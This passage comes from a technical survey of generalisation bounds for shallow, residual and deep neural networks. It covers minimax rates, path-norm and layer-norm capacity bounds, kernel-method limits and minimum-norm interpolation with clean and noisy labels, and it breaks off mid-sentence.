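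The faster rate depends on the loss being smooth. The absolute error has a corner at zero, because its slope has magnitude 1 however small the error is. Srebro and colleagues show that for losses with such corners, the risk may fall only as $1/\sqrt n$ even when some function in the class has zero risk. This is compatible with a rate of $1/n$ for the squared error, since a mean squared error of order $1/n$ implies a mean absolute error of order at most $1/\sqrt n$.

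With noisy labels, the bound applies to the norm-constrained estimator, but an exact fit may need a much larger norm than the target. The noise makes $R^*$ positive, so the term $\sqrt{HR^*}\,\mathrm{Rad}_n$ eventually dominates. For example, noise of variance 0.02 gives $R^*=0.01$. With 3,072 inputs and $C=1$, the term then dominates after about 7,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. From there, the excess risk falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Srebro and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable in general for norm-limited classes, even with the squared loss.

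### The limit for clean samples

Voigtlaender (2022), in *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, worked out how much any method could improve on the $1/n$ rate for a closely related class of functions. These have the form

$$f(x)=\int F(\xi)\,e^{2\pi i\,x\cdot\xi}\,d\xi,\qquad \int(1+|\xi|)^\sigma\,|F(\xi)|\,d\xi\le1 .$$

The smoothness $\sigma=1$ corresponds to Barron's original norm. Functions with $\sigma=2$ also belong to the Barron space for ReLU networks.

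The sampling number is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee from $n$ exact function values, if it may also choose where to sample. Voigtlaender proved upper and lower bounds that agree up to logarithms. The best root-mean-square error is of order $n^{-(1/2+\sigma/d)}$, so the squared error is of order

$$n^{-(1+2\sigma/d)} .$$

For $\sigma=2$, the exponent is 1.8 in five dimensions, 1.4 in ten and 1.04 in a hundred.

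The lower bound uses a sum of small bumps that is zero at every sample point, so no method can distinguish it from the zero function. A version of the argument covers randomised methods. Since a bounded norm with $\sigma=2$ implies a bounded Barron norm, no method can guarantee a squared error that falls faster than $n^{-(1+4/d)}$ for all targets in a Barron ball. In high dimension, the minimum-norm estimator's exponent of 1 is therefore close to the best possible.

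Voigtlaender's upper bound is for a method that divides the domain into boxes, recovers a sparse Fourier expansion on each, and patches the pieces together, so it does not guarantee the same rate for minimum-norm networks. The method also uses specially chosen sample points, and he leaves open whether random points would do as well. His constants depend on $d$ in a way he does not track, so the fast rate may begin only at a very large sample size.

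These rates are for the average squared error. For the largest error anywhere in the domain, the best possible exponent is only $\sigma/d$. With $\sigma=2$ and $d=100$, halving the largest error takes about $10^{15}$ times as many samples.

### Noisy labels and metric entropy

When the labels contain noise, the achievable rate depends on how many meaningfully different functions the class contains. Let $N(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that cover the class, with distance measured as root-mean-square difference. Suppose the metric entropy, $\ln N(\varepsilon)$, is of order $\varepsilon^{-p}$ for some $p$ between 0 and 2, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$.

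If two functions are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, their squared differences at $n$ inputs add up to about $n\varepsilon^2$. When one of them is the target, the other fits the noisy labels better with a probability of roughly $\exp(-n\varepsilon^2/(8\sigma^2))$. To rule out $N(\varepsilon)$ wrong candidates at once, this probability must be below $1/N(\varepsilon)$, so $n\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$ must be at least of order $\ln N(\varepsilon)$. The two balance when

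$$\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2}\approx\varepsilon^{-p},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \varepsilon^2\approx\left(\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-2/(2+p)} .$$

A general theorem by Yang and Barron gives the matching lower bound. The bound holds because identifying one of $N(\varepsilon)$ functions takes $\ln N(\varepsilon)$ units of information, and the labels provide only about $n\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$. Together, the two bounds give the minimax rate, which is how fast the worst-case error over the class falls for the best possible method.

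A Rademacher bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ implies only $p=2$, up to logarithms, and the rate is then $n^{-1/2}$. The class of networks with limited norm is smaller than this suggests, because neurons with nearby weights have nearly the same output. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and $n$-widths*, used this to find the exact order of the entropy for the unit ball of the variation space. With $2^k$ balls, the smallest radius that covers the class is of order

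$$k^{-\frac12-\frac{3}{2d}}=k^{-\frac{d+3}{2d}} .$$

Solving for $k$ gives a metric entropy of order $\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)}$, so $p=2d/(d+3)$. Liu and colleagues quote this exponent as $(2d+3)/(2d)$, which does not match the minimax rate they later cite.

Substituting $p=2d/(d+3)$ gives a squared error of order

$$n^{-\frac{d+3}{2d+3}} .$$

In *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, Parhi and Nowak (2021) proved that a norm-constrained estimator reaches this rate up to logarithms, and that no method can do better. Their norm is the path norm with Euclidean input weights. It leaves out biases and any linear part of the function, which the network can represent through a direct connection from input to output. If the target's norm is at most $C$, their upper bound grows as $C^{2d/(2d+3)}$, slightly slower than linearly in $C$.

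The estimator fits the noisy labels by least squares subject to the limit $C$. Training a network with weight decay solves the same problem if the optimiser reaches a global minimum, the penalty weight corresponds to $C$, and the network has at least $n-d-1$ neurons. The penalty weight that corresponds to $C$ also depends on the data. In one dimension the rate is $n^{-4/5}$, which statisticians already knew for piecewise linear splines whose corners adapt to the data.

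*Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU$^k$ neural networks* (2023) derives the same minimax rate for the unit ball of the variation space. Li, Liu and Shi (2026) showed in *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* that a penalty on the path norm with absolute input weights, which E and colleagues use, reaches this rate up to a factor of $\ln n$. Their result only requires the noise to have tails that decay at least as fast as a Gaussian's.

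### A bound with an explicit dimension factor

In all of these minimax results, how the constants grow with $d$ is unspecified. Liu and colleagues accept a slightly slower rate to control this growth. They prove that for $d\ge5$ the metric entropy of networks with path norm at most 1 is at most a universal constant times $d\,\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+2)}$. With $p=2d/(d+2)$, the rate becomes $n^{-(d+2)/(2d+2)}$.

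Their theorem concerns a network of width $m$ with path norm at most $Q$, trained with a path-norm penalty of weight $\lambda$. The labels may be unbounded, provided that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[|y|^k\mid x\bigr]\le c\,k!\,M^k\qquad\text{for every whole number }k,$$

where $c$ and $M$ are constants. This condition covers Gaussian noise and noise with heavier, exponentially decaying tails. After training, they clip the predictions to lie between $-T$ and $T$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, some global minimiser of the penalised loss then has a mean squared distance from the regression function of at most order

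$$\lambda+\frac{Q^2}{m}+Q^2d^{1/3}\,n^{-\frac{d+2}{2d+2}}\ln\frac4\delta+T\,cM^2\exp\left(-\frac{T}{4cM^2}\right).$$

The term $\lambda$ is the error from the penalty, and setting $\lambda=1/n$ makes it negligible. The term $Q^2/m$ is the error from using only $m$ neurons. The last term comes from clipping, and falls to order $\ln(n)/n$ if $T$ is $4cM^2\ln n$.

The confidence parameter multiplies the main term in this bound instead of adding a separate one. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ raises the main term by a factor of 2.5. In high dimension, where the rate is close to $n^{-1/2}$, offsetting the increase takes more than six times as many examples, compared with less than twice as many for E and colleagues' bound.

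The improved exponent also lowers the bound very little in high dimension. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 inputs, replacing $n^{-1/2}$ by $n^{-(d+2)/(2d+2)}$ lowers it by only 0.2 percent. The new bound also has a much larger dimension factor. Liu and colleagues write this factor as $d^{1/3}$ for simplicity, though the exponent they derive is close to 1/4 for large $d$. Even $d^{1/4}$ is about 7.4 here, compared with about 3 for the $\sqrt{\ln(2d)}$ in the earlier bound. Ignoring other constants, the faster rate would make up for this difference only beyond $10^{2,000}$ examples.

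### Kernel methods on the same targets

A linear method's predictions depend linearly on the labels once the inputs are fixed. Kernel ridge regression, which penalises the squared norm of a function in a kernel's function space, is an example. A norm-constrained network is not linear in this sense, because the labels influence which neurons it uses.

Parhi and Nowak proved that for uniformly distributed inputs, every linear method has a worst-case squared error of at least order $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ on their class of targets. A simple linear method shows where this exponent comes from. It fits a linear combination of $q$ functions chosen without using the labels. By a result of Siegel and Xu, even the best choice leaves a squared approximation error of order $q^{-3/d}$. Estimating the $q$ coefficients from noisy labels adds an error of order $q/n$. The sum is smallest when $q$ is about $n^{d/(d+3)}$,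 and is then of order $n^{-3/(d+3)}$.

Liu and colleagues give the lower bound for kernel methods as $n^{-1/d}$, citing Parhi and Nowak as one of two sources. This bound is stronger than the one in Parhi and Nowak's theorem, and the calculation above shows that it cannot hold for every linear method when the inputs are uniform. Both exponents still approach zero as $d$ grows, so the qualitative conclusion is the same.

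The table gives the exponent $\alpha$ for a squared error of order $n^{-\alpha}$ with noisy labels.

| Result | Formula for $\alpha$ | $d=5$ | $d=10$ | $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax rate for shallow networks | $(d+3)/(2d+3)$ | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| Liu and colleagues' bound for networks | $(d+2)/(2d+2)$ | 0.583 | 0.545 | 0.505 |
| Parhi and Nowak's limit for linear methods | $3/(d+3)$ | 0.375 | 0.231 | 0.029 |
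| Limit for kernel methods as Liu and colleagues state it | $1/d$ | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

In ten dimensions, halving the squared error takes 3.4 times as many examples at the minimax rate and 20 times as many at the best linear rate. In a hundred dimensions, the factors are 3.9 and about 22 billion.

The separation is between methods that choose features in advance and methods that choose them after seeing the labels. Voigtlaender proved that linear methods suffer from the curse of dimensionality even when they recover his class of functions from exact samples, so noise does not cause the separation.

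The lower bound concerns the hardest targets in the class, and a kernel method can do well on others. Parhi and Nowak illustrated this by fitting noisy samples of two functions in the plane with a thin-plate spline, which is a kernel method, and with a ReLU network trained with weight decay. Both methods recovered the shape of the first function, a sum of three Gaussian bumps, well. The second was a triangular wave that varied in only one direction, and the network recovered it well but the spline recovered it poorly. They compared the fits by eye and tuned the penalties by hand for each method.

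A similar experiment in one dimension shows the cause. The target oscillated rapidly in one region and slowly elsewhere. With a large penalty, a cubic smoothing spline flattened the rapid oscillations, and with a small penalty it followed the noise where the target oscillated slowly. The network could place more corners in the region of rapid oscillation. This advantage exists even with a single input, where the best rate for linear estimators is $n^{-3/4}$ and the minimax rate is $n^{-4/5}$.

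### Constants that may grow with the dimension

An exponent near one half doesn't by itself rule out the curse of dimensionality, because the constant in front of the rate may grow exponentially with $d$. Liu and colleagues raise this concern about the minimax bounds that rely on Siegel and Xu's entropy estimate. If the constant were $2^d$, for example, offsetting it at $d=100$ would take about $10^{59}$ times as many examples.

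With such a constant, the faster rate would appear only at larger sample sizes, but norm-penalised networks would still do at least as well as the slower bounds guarantee. E and colleagues' 2018 bound for path-norm penalties has a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ and no such constant. Both bounds apply to targets in Barron space, so the best achievable error is at most the smaller of the two.

Only the improvement over $1/\sqrt n$ is therefore at stake. The minimax exponent exceeds one half by $3/(4d+6)$. If the constants were equal, the squared error with a million examples would be smaller at the minimax rate than at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate by a factor of 4.9 in five dimensions, 2.5 in ten and 1.11 in a hundred. For noisy labels, the faster rate matters mainly when the inputs have few dimensions, whereas the improvement to $1/n$ for clean labels does not shrink as the dimension grows.

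### A norm that makes interpolation slow

These rates depend on which functions have a small norm. In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, Li and colleagues show that weighting the same neurons differently in the norm can bring back the curse of dimensionality, even with clean labels and an exact minimum-norm fit.

The inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. A ReLU neuron has the form $\mathrm{relu}(\xi\cdot x-t)$, where $\xi$ has length one. If $t$ is close to 1, the neuron is active only on a small cap of height $1-t$ at the edge of the ball. The ordinary variation norm charges $|a|$ for an output weight $a$, wherever the neuron is active. The weighted norm charges

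$$(1-t)^{(d+2)/4}\,|a| .$$

In ten dimensions the factor is $(1-t)^3$. For a cap of height 0.05, an output weight of 8,000 therefore adds no more to the weighted norm than an output weight of 1 on a neuron with $t=0$. The resulting function has weighted norm at most 1 but rises to 400 at the boundary.

Let $h$ be the largest distance from any point in the ball to the nearest training input. Li and colleagues proved that if $h$ is small enough, every minimum-norm interpolant of a target $f$ has a root-mean-square error of at most order

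$$h^{3/4}\,\|f\|_{\mathcal V},$$

where $\|f\|_{\mathcal V}$ is the weighted norm. For neurons that apply the $s$-th power of the ReLU, the exponent is $(2s+1)/4$. The bound involves no probability or confidence parameter, because it holds for every set of inputs with a given $h$.

This rate is slow because balls of radius $h$ around the $n$ training inputs must cover the whole domain, so $h$ must be at least $n^{-1/d}$. Even with evenly spread inputs, the bound on the squared error falls only as $n^{-3/(2d)}$. In ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about a hundred times as many examples.

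Li and colleagues also proved that the exponent is sharp when every training input is at least a fixed multiple of $h$ away from the boundary. A neuron whose cap lies entirely in this empty outer layer outputs zero at every training input. If that neuron is the target, all the labels are zero, so the minimum-norm interpolant is the zero function and the error is the entire neuron. On a cap of height $\eta$, a ReLU neuron with output weight 1 has a root-mean-square size of order $\eta^{1+(d+1)/4}$. A neuron with weighted norm 1 can have an output weight of $\eta^{-(d+2)/4}$, which raises the size to order $\eta^{3/4}$. Since $\eta$ can be proportional to $h$, this matches the upper bound.

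Their condition keeps all the inputs away from the boundary, which random inputs would not do. The curse remains for uniformly random inputs, however. A cap of height $\eta$ occupies a share of the ball of order $\eta^{(d+1)/2}$. When this share is about $1/n$, there is a substantial probability that no training input falls in the cap. A neuron on this cap with weighted norm 1 then produces a squared error of order $n^{-3/(d+1)}$. With the ordinary variation norm, the same neuron can have an output weight of only 1, and its squared error is of order

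$$n^{-1-4/(d+1)} .$$

This is even smaller than the $1/n$ rate for clean labels, so neurons on unseen caps do not prevent a fast rate when the norm penalises them fully.

Li and colleagues show that $m$ neurons can approximate any function in the weighted space with a squared error of order $m^{-1-3/d}$, the same rate as for the ordinary variation space. A small network can therefore represent such a target accurately, but finding that network may take a number of samples exponential in $d$, because the samples can miss the caps where the target is large.

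## Minimum-norm and norm-constrained deep networks

The error bound for two-layer networks depends on two facts. Bounding the norm limits capacity at any width, and some network fits the data exactly with a norm at most a fixed multiple of the target's. E and colleagues established both for residual networks. Norm-based capacity bounds also exist for plain deep networks, but recent error bounds for these networks mostly concern estimators that limit or penalise a norm and need not fit every label.

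### The weighted path norm

A residual network keeps a list of $D$ numbers, its state, and each layer adds a correction to it. With $L$ layers, E and colleagues' version is

$$z_0=V\tilde x,\qquad z_{l+1}=z_l+\frac1L\,U_l\,\mathrm{relu}(W_lz_l),\qquad f(x)=\alpha\cdot z_L .$$

Here $\tilde x=(x,1)$, and $V$ copies it into the first $d+1$ coordinates of the state and sets the others to zero. Each layer has $m$ neurons, with input weights in $W_l$ and output weights in $U_l$.

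At every layer, a signal can pass through a neuron or skip the layer, so there are many routes from input to output. The ordinary path norm adds up the products of absolute weights along all of them. E, Ma and Wang (2019), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks*, introduced a weighted path norm that also multiplies each product by $3^p$, where $p$ is the number of neurons on the route. In matrix form,

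$$\|\theta\|_{C}=|\alpha|^\top\Bigl(I+\tfrac3L|U_{L-1}||W_{L-1}|\Bigr)\cdots\Bigl(I+\tfrac3L|U_0||W_0|\Bigr)|V|\,\mathbf 1,$$

where the bars replace every entry by its absolute value and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Suppose, for example, that the state is a single number and all the weights equal 1. The weighted path norm is then $(1+3/L)^L$, which approaches $e^3\approx20$ as the depth grows, while the ordinary path norm approaches $e\approx2.7$.

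The factor of 3 pays for the capacity that each neuron can add. A neuron in a deep layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs and of earlier neurons' outputs. To match random signs, it can do no better than put its weight on the best earlier neuron or the best input coordinate. Allowing either sign for the earlier neuron costs a factor of 2, as in the two-layer proof, and the input coordinates add at most 1. Passing through a neuron therefore raises the bound on the match by a factor of at most 3, which the norm has already charged. The result is

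$$\mathrm{Rad}_n\le3Q\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}$$

for all residual networks with weighted path norm at most $Q$, whatever their depth or width.

E, Ma and Wang compared the weighted path norm with the ordinary path norm and two others. Only the weighted path norm gave an estimation error that did not depend on depth. With the ordinary path norm, the error bound grew exponentially with depth, because the capacity bound included a contribution from every layer, even those that a path skips.

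They used the norm as a penalty, so their estimator need not interpolate. For a target with Barron norm $B$, the risk is at most of order

$$\frac{B^2}{Lm}+\frac{B+1}{\sqrt n},$$

apart from logarithms and the confidence term. Only the total number of neurons, $Lm$, matters here, so ten layers of 100 neurons have the same guarantee as one layer of 1,000. The bound also covers noise with rapidly decaying tails, at the cost of further logarithmic factors.

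### Infinitely many layers

Each layer changes the state by an amount of order $1/L$. As $L$ grows, the state therefore follows a differential equation, in which a time $t$ between 0 and 1 replaces the layer number:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\mathbb{E}_{(U,W)\sim\rho_t}\bigl[U\,\mathrm{relu}(Wz)\bigr].$$

The distribution $\rho_t$ describes the weights at depth $t$. The resulting functions $\alpha\cdot z(1)$ form the flow-induced function space, which replaces Barron space.

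Its norm is based on the limit of the weighted path norm. Let $n(t)$ start at $|V|\mathbf 1$ and grow according to $dn/dt=3\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[|U||W|]\,n$. The norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal D_1}$ is the smallest value, over all representations of $f$, of

$$|\alpha|^\top n(1)+\|n(1)\|_1-(d+1).$$

The part after the first plus sign measures how much the state grows. The published definition subtracts $D$ instead of the starting value $d+1$, which would give the zero function a negative norm whenever $D>d+1$.

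### The theorem for minimum-norm residual networks

Suppose the labels are clean and the target belongs to the flow-induced space with $D$ state coordinates and $m$ neurons per layer. E and colleagues fit it with a slightly larger residual network, which has $D+d+2$ state coordinates and $m+1$ neurons per layer. If the network is deep enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the exact fit with the smallest weighted path norm has a risk at most of order

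$$\bigl(1+\|f^*\|_{\mathcal D_1}^2\bigr)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4d/\delta)}{n}} .$$

This is the two-layer bound with $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal D_1}$ in place of the Barron norm and the dimension and confidence terms combined under one square root. The proof follows the two-layer one. A residual network with norm at most $9\|f^*\|_{\mathcal D_1}$ approximates the target, and the two-layer correcting network removes the remaining errors at the training inputs. To fit the correction into a deep network, E and colleagues place one of its neurons in each layer. Each of these neurons takes the original inputs and adds its output to a spare state coordinate that no other neuron uses as input. Each path then passes through at most one of these neurons, so the correction's weighted path norm is three times its two-layer path norm. The correction adds at most $3\|f^*\|_{\mathcal D_1}$, so the total is at most $12\|f^*\|_{\mathcal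 D_1}$.

With the larger constants, the bound is about 22 for a target of norm 1 and the earlier example of 50,000 images with 3,072 inputs each, compared with 1.36 using E and colleagues' two-layer constants. Bringing it below 0.5, which always predicting zero guarantees, takes about 100 million examples.

The depth must be at least a universal constant times the largest of

$$\bigl(m^4D^6c_0^2\|f^*\|_{\mathcal D_1}^2\bigr)^6,\qquad \left(\frac{96nm^2}{\lambda_n}\right)^{3/2},\qquad \frac{n(1+D)}{\lambda_n},\qquad \frac{n^2\ln(2n)}{\lambda_n^2}.$$

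Here $\lambda_n$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the two-layer kernel matrix, and $c_0$ measures the size of the target's weights at the first layer and how abruptly their distribution changes with depth. The proof in fact requires another factor of $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal D_1}^2$ inside the second expression.

The required depth is polynomial in the dimension but too large for any practical network, because the sixth power turns $D^6$ into $D^{36}$. The state has at least $d+1$ coordinates, so with one input variable and all other factors equal to 1, the first expression is at least $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion layers. With 784 pixels, it is at least about $10^{104}$. The exponent 6 comes from a parameter that E and colleagues set to ½ in the proof. Values close to 1 would reduce the exponent to nearly 3, but 784 pixels would still require about $10^{52}$ layers.

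A much weaker condition is enough when the target belongs to Barron space. The convex-hull argument gives a two-layer interpolant with $n$ neurons and path norm at most $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$. Distributing those neurons over the layers produces a residual network with weighted path norm at most $3\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$. This network needs only $d+2$ state coordinates and $Lm\ge n$ neurons in total, however close together the inputs are. The argument for a $1/n$ rate with clean labels still applies, since it requires only an exact fit from a class with small Rademacher complexity. Depth therefore does little harm for Barron targets, but the guarantee is no better than the one for a two-layer network. The convex-hull argument does not apply directly to other targets in the flow-induced space, because their neurons build on earlier neurons and the function is not simply an average of neurons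 that read the inputs.

### Products of layer norms

In a plain deep network, every signal passes through every layer:

$$f(x)=A_L\,\mathrm{relu}\bigl(A_{L-1}\cdots\mathrm{relu}(A_1x+b_1)\cdots+b_{L-1}\bigr)+b_L .$$

The usual way to measure its size is to multiply the norms of its layers. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, measure a layer by the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron, and include the biases by adding a constant coordinate to each layer's input. If the product of these norms is at most $K$ and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, then

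$$\mathrm{Rad}_n\le\frac{2K\sqrt{L+2+\ln(d+1)}}{\sqrt n}$$

at every width. They take the argument from Golowich and colleagues, whose method avoids the factor of $2^L$ that appears when a proof removes the layers one at a time and pays a factor of 2 for each.

The method bounds an exponential instead. Let $S$ be the largest value of $\sum_i\xi_if(x_i)$ in the class. Removing all the layers gives, for every $t>0$,

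$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{tS}\le2^L\cdot2(d+1)\,e^{t^2K^2n/2}.$$

The factor $2(d+1)$ comes from choosing an input coordinate and its sign. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ shows that the mean of $S$ is at most

$$\frac{L\ln2+\ln(2d+2)}{t}+\frac{tK^2n}{2},$$

and the best $t$ gives a bound of order $K\sqrt{n(L+\ln d)}$. The logarithm has turned $2^L$ into a term proportional to $L$. With 784 inputs, going from 10 layers to 100 raises the factor multiplying $K/\sqrt n$ only from 8.6 to 20.8.

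The product $K$ can grow much faster. If every layer has norm 2, twenty layers have a product of about a million. The product may be large even if the function is simple, as Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*. They consider

$$Z(x)=\tfrac12-\mathrm{relu}(x-\tfrac12)-\mathrm{relu}(\tfrac12-x),$$

which rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying $Z$ again changes nothing, because $Z$ leaves every number between 0 and ½ as it is. However, each copy has two layers of spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so a network with $k$ copies has a spectral norm product of $2^k$. After 20 copies the product exceeds a million, although the function still has slope at most 1.

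Products of Frobenius norms are related to weight decay. The rescaling argument for two-layer networks also works for whole layers when there are no biases. The smallest sum of squared weights that rescaling can reach is

$$L\left(\prod_{l=1}^L\|A_l\|_F\right)^{2/L}.$$

The exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights therefore also has the smallest product of Frobenius norms. But in a deep network, weight decay penalises large products only weakly. With ten layers, multiplying the product by 1,000 raises the minimum sum by a factor of only about four.

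### Functions built from small parts

Depth should help most when the target is itself a composition. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) studies targets that can be drawn as a layered diagram. The raw inputs are at the bottom, and each node above them applies a function to the outputs of a few nodes one level down. In a binary tree with eight inputs, for example, four functions of two variables feed two more, which feed a last one.

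Their estimator minimises the empirical risk over plain deep networks of a suitable depth whose product of Frobenius norms, including biases, is at most $K$. The width can be any value above a threshold, so the network can be overparameterised. The estimator fits the labels exactly, whether noisy or clean, only if some network within the norm limit does so.

Raising $K$ improves the approximation of the target but also increases the capacity. Let the squared approximation error be of order $K^{-\gamma}$. The estimation error is of order $K/\sqrt n$, apart from a factor that depends on the depth. The two are equal when

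$$K\approx n^{1/(2(\gamma+1))},\qquad\text{which gives an excess risk of order}\qquad n^{-\gamma/(2\gamma+2)} .$$

The exponent $\gamma$ depends on the structure of the target. Suppose there are $T$ levels and every node has $q$ inputs and smoothness $s\ge1$, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. Huang and colleagues' result then gives

$$\gamma=\frac{4s}{T\,\bigl[\,2+q\,(2\lceil\log_2(q+r)\rceil+3)\,\bigr]},$$

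where $r$ is the largest whole number below $s$. The number of raw inputs, $d$, does not appear directly.

In a binary tree, $q=2$ and $T=\log_2d$. With $s=2$, the bracket equals 16, so $\gamma=1/(2\log_2d)$ and the excess risk is of order

$$n^{-1/(2+4\log_2d)} .$$

For eight inputs the exponent is $1/14$. With a million examples, the best limit is $K\approx n^{3/7}\approx370$, and the bound is about 0.37 if all constants are 1. The constants grow only polynomially with $d$, so the bound avoids the curse of dimensionality.

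It is still very slow, because the norms of the levels are multiplied together. Halving the approximation error requires a norm 16 times as large in the part of the network for each level, so the product grows by a factor of $16^{\log_2 d}$. This factor is 4,096 for eight inputs and about $10^{12}$ for 1,024.

The table compares the exponent with two benchmarks that Huang and colleagues cite. One is the minimax rate for functions of smoothness 2 on all $d$ inputs, which does not account for the tree. The other comes from analyses of compositional targets in which the model is limited to fewer parameters than examples.

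| Inputs | Norm-constrained networks on a tree | Minimax rate without the tree | Parameter counting on a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.071 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 128 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.667 |
| 1,024 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.667 |

For trees with up to 64 inputs, a method that ignores the structure has a better guaranteed rate than the norm-constrained network. The structure improves the norm-based guarantee only for larger trees, and parameter counting gives a much faster rate for trees of every size. Huang and colleagues do not know whether their rates are sharp, so the gap may be due to the proof.

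They also point out that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently can be represented by small parts. This makes the class very broad, but a long computation may need many levels, and $\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to their number.

### Faster rates for smooth targets

The same balance gives rates for smooth targets without a compositional structure. Jiao and colleagues limit the product of largest row sums and obtain a squared approximation error of order $K^{-2s/(d+1)}$, and hence an excess risk of order

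$$n^{-s/(d+1+2s)} .$$

Their estimator is again a constrained minimiser that need not interpolate, and its width can be arbitrarily large. The minimax rate is $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, whose exponent approaches 1 for very smooth targets, but balancing $K^{-\gamma}$ against $K/\sqrt n$ cannot give an exponent above ½, however large $\gamma$ is. Jiao and colleagues attribute the gap to this global $1/\sqrt n$ bound combined with their approximation bound. A faster rate needs a sharper estimate of capacity near the target, such as the one behind the minimax results for shallow networks.

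Shi and colleagues reach the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor with a different norm, the split spectral norm. In the example of $Z$, the two neurons of a copy are never active together, because one receives the negative of the other's input. The split spectral norm excludes such combinations by definition, since it is the largest spectral norm of any submatrix of the weight matrix that leaves out one neuron from each opposite pair. The product of these norms is 1 for $Z$, however many copies the network contains.

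To approximate smooth functions, a network must multiply numbers, which it can do by squaring them. The standard construction approximates $x^2$ with repeated zigzags, and each repetition multiplies the spectral norm product by about 8.5. Shi and colleagues rescale the zigzags so that their slopes never exceed 1. Their network of width 3 and depth $k$ approximates $x^2$ to within $2^{-k}$, and its split product is at most $\sqrt{2e}\approx2.3$ at every depth. With related constructions, they approximate any function of smoothness $s>d/2+1$ to any accuracy by adding layers, while the width and the split product stay fixed.

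The estimator minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the split product. It accepts a looser fit in exchange for a smaller norm, so it does not generally interpolate. The expected split product stays bounded as the sample grows, which limits how much a small change to an input can alter a prediction. But limiting spectral norms does not stop capacity from growing with width, so limiting the split product, which is never larger than the spectral norm product, does not either. The theorem therefore relies on suitable choices of network size and penalty.

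Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, replace the ReLU with smooth activation functions such as GELU, which many language models use. Their estimator minimises the empirical risk subject to a limit on the size of each weight. When the labels have Gaussian noise, seven layers are enough to reach the minimax rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for every smoothness $s$. ReLU networks of fixed depth cannot approximate very smooth functions as efficiently, because they are piecewise linear with a limited number of pieces.

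This limit hardly restricts the weights. For ten inputs and $s=2$, it grows like $n^5$, which is about $3\times10^{23}$ for 50,000 examples. The number of parameters, of order $n^{d/(2s+d)}$, controls the capacity instead. This number grows more slowly than $n$, so for large samples the network is not overparameterised and generally cannot fit noisy labels exactly.

For ten inputs and smoothness 7, the four results give the following exponents.

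| Result | Main limit on capacity | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, with one level | product of Frobenius norms | 0.10 |
| Jiao and colleagues | product of largest row sums | 0.28 |
| Shi and colleagues | network size and split spectral product | 0.58 |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | number of parameters | 0.58 |

The results that allow unlimited width have the slower rates.

### Exact fits in plain deep networks

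The capacity bound directly implies a guarantee for exact fits. Suppose the labels are clean and the target is itself a deep network that fits inside the one being trained and has norm product $K_0$. The target is then one of the exact fits, so the minimum-norm fit has a norm product of at most $K_0$. With clipped outputs, its risk is at most of order $K_0\sqrt{(L+\ln d)/n}$, apart from the confidence term. The argument for smooth losses improves this to $K_0^2(L+\ln d)/n$, up to powers of $\ln n$. Without biases, the same reasoning applies to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

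This comparison fails for most smooth functions because they are not finite networks. In the constructions of Jiao and Huang and their colleagues, the norm product grows without limit as the approximation improves. Correcting the remaining errors at the training inputs therefore doesn't keep the interpolant's norm bounded as $n$ grows, whereas for Barron targets it does. The capacity bound can still give a guarantee, but only if the norm grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

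Shi and colleagues' approximating networks keep their split product bounded, but a theorem for minimum-norm fits would also need a bound on the norm of the correction and a capacity bound that holds at the widths or depths required for an exact fit. Huang and colleagues suggest instead proving rates for estimators with a norm penalty, then shrinking the penalty until the estimators approach the minimum-norm interpolant. They describe this connection as largely open for deep networks.

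## What label noise does to exact minimum-norm fits

With clean labels, the target $f^*$ passes through every training point, so the minimum-norm fit has norm at most that of $f^*$. Now suppose that $y_i=f^*(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Then $f^*$ does not fit most of the labels exactly, so its norm no longer bounds the norm of the minimum-norm fit.

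A norm moderately larger than the target's would do little harm. Li and colleagues show that their rate for clean labels still holds, with an extra factor of order $1+C_0$, for any interpolant whose norm is at most $C_0$ times the target's. With noisy labels, however, the norm of an exact fit keeps growing as the training set grows.

### The cost of fitting noise

The Rademacher bound for two-layer networks implies a minimum rate of growth. Suppose the target is zero and the labels are $\sigma\xi_i$, where the $\xi_i$ are random signs. An interpolant $f$ matches these signs perfectly, so the average of $\xi_if(x_i)$ is $\sigma$. Networks with path norm at most $Q$ can reach only $2Q\sqrt{2\ln(2d+2)/n}$ on average. The average path norm of the minimum-norm fit is therefore at least

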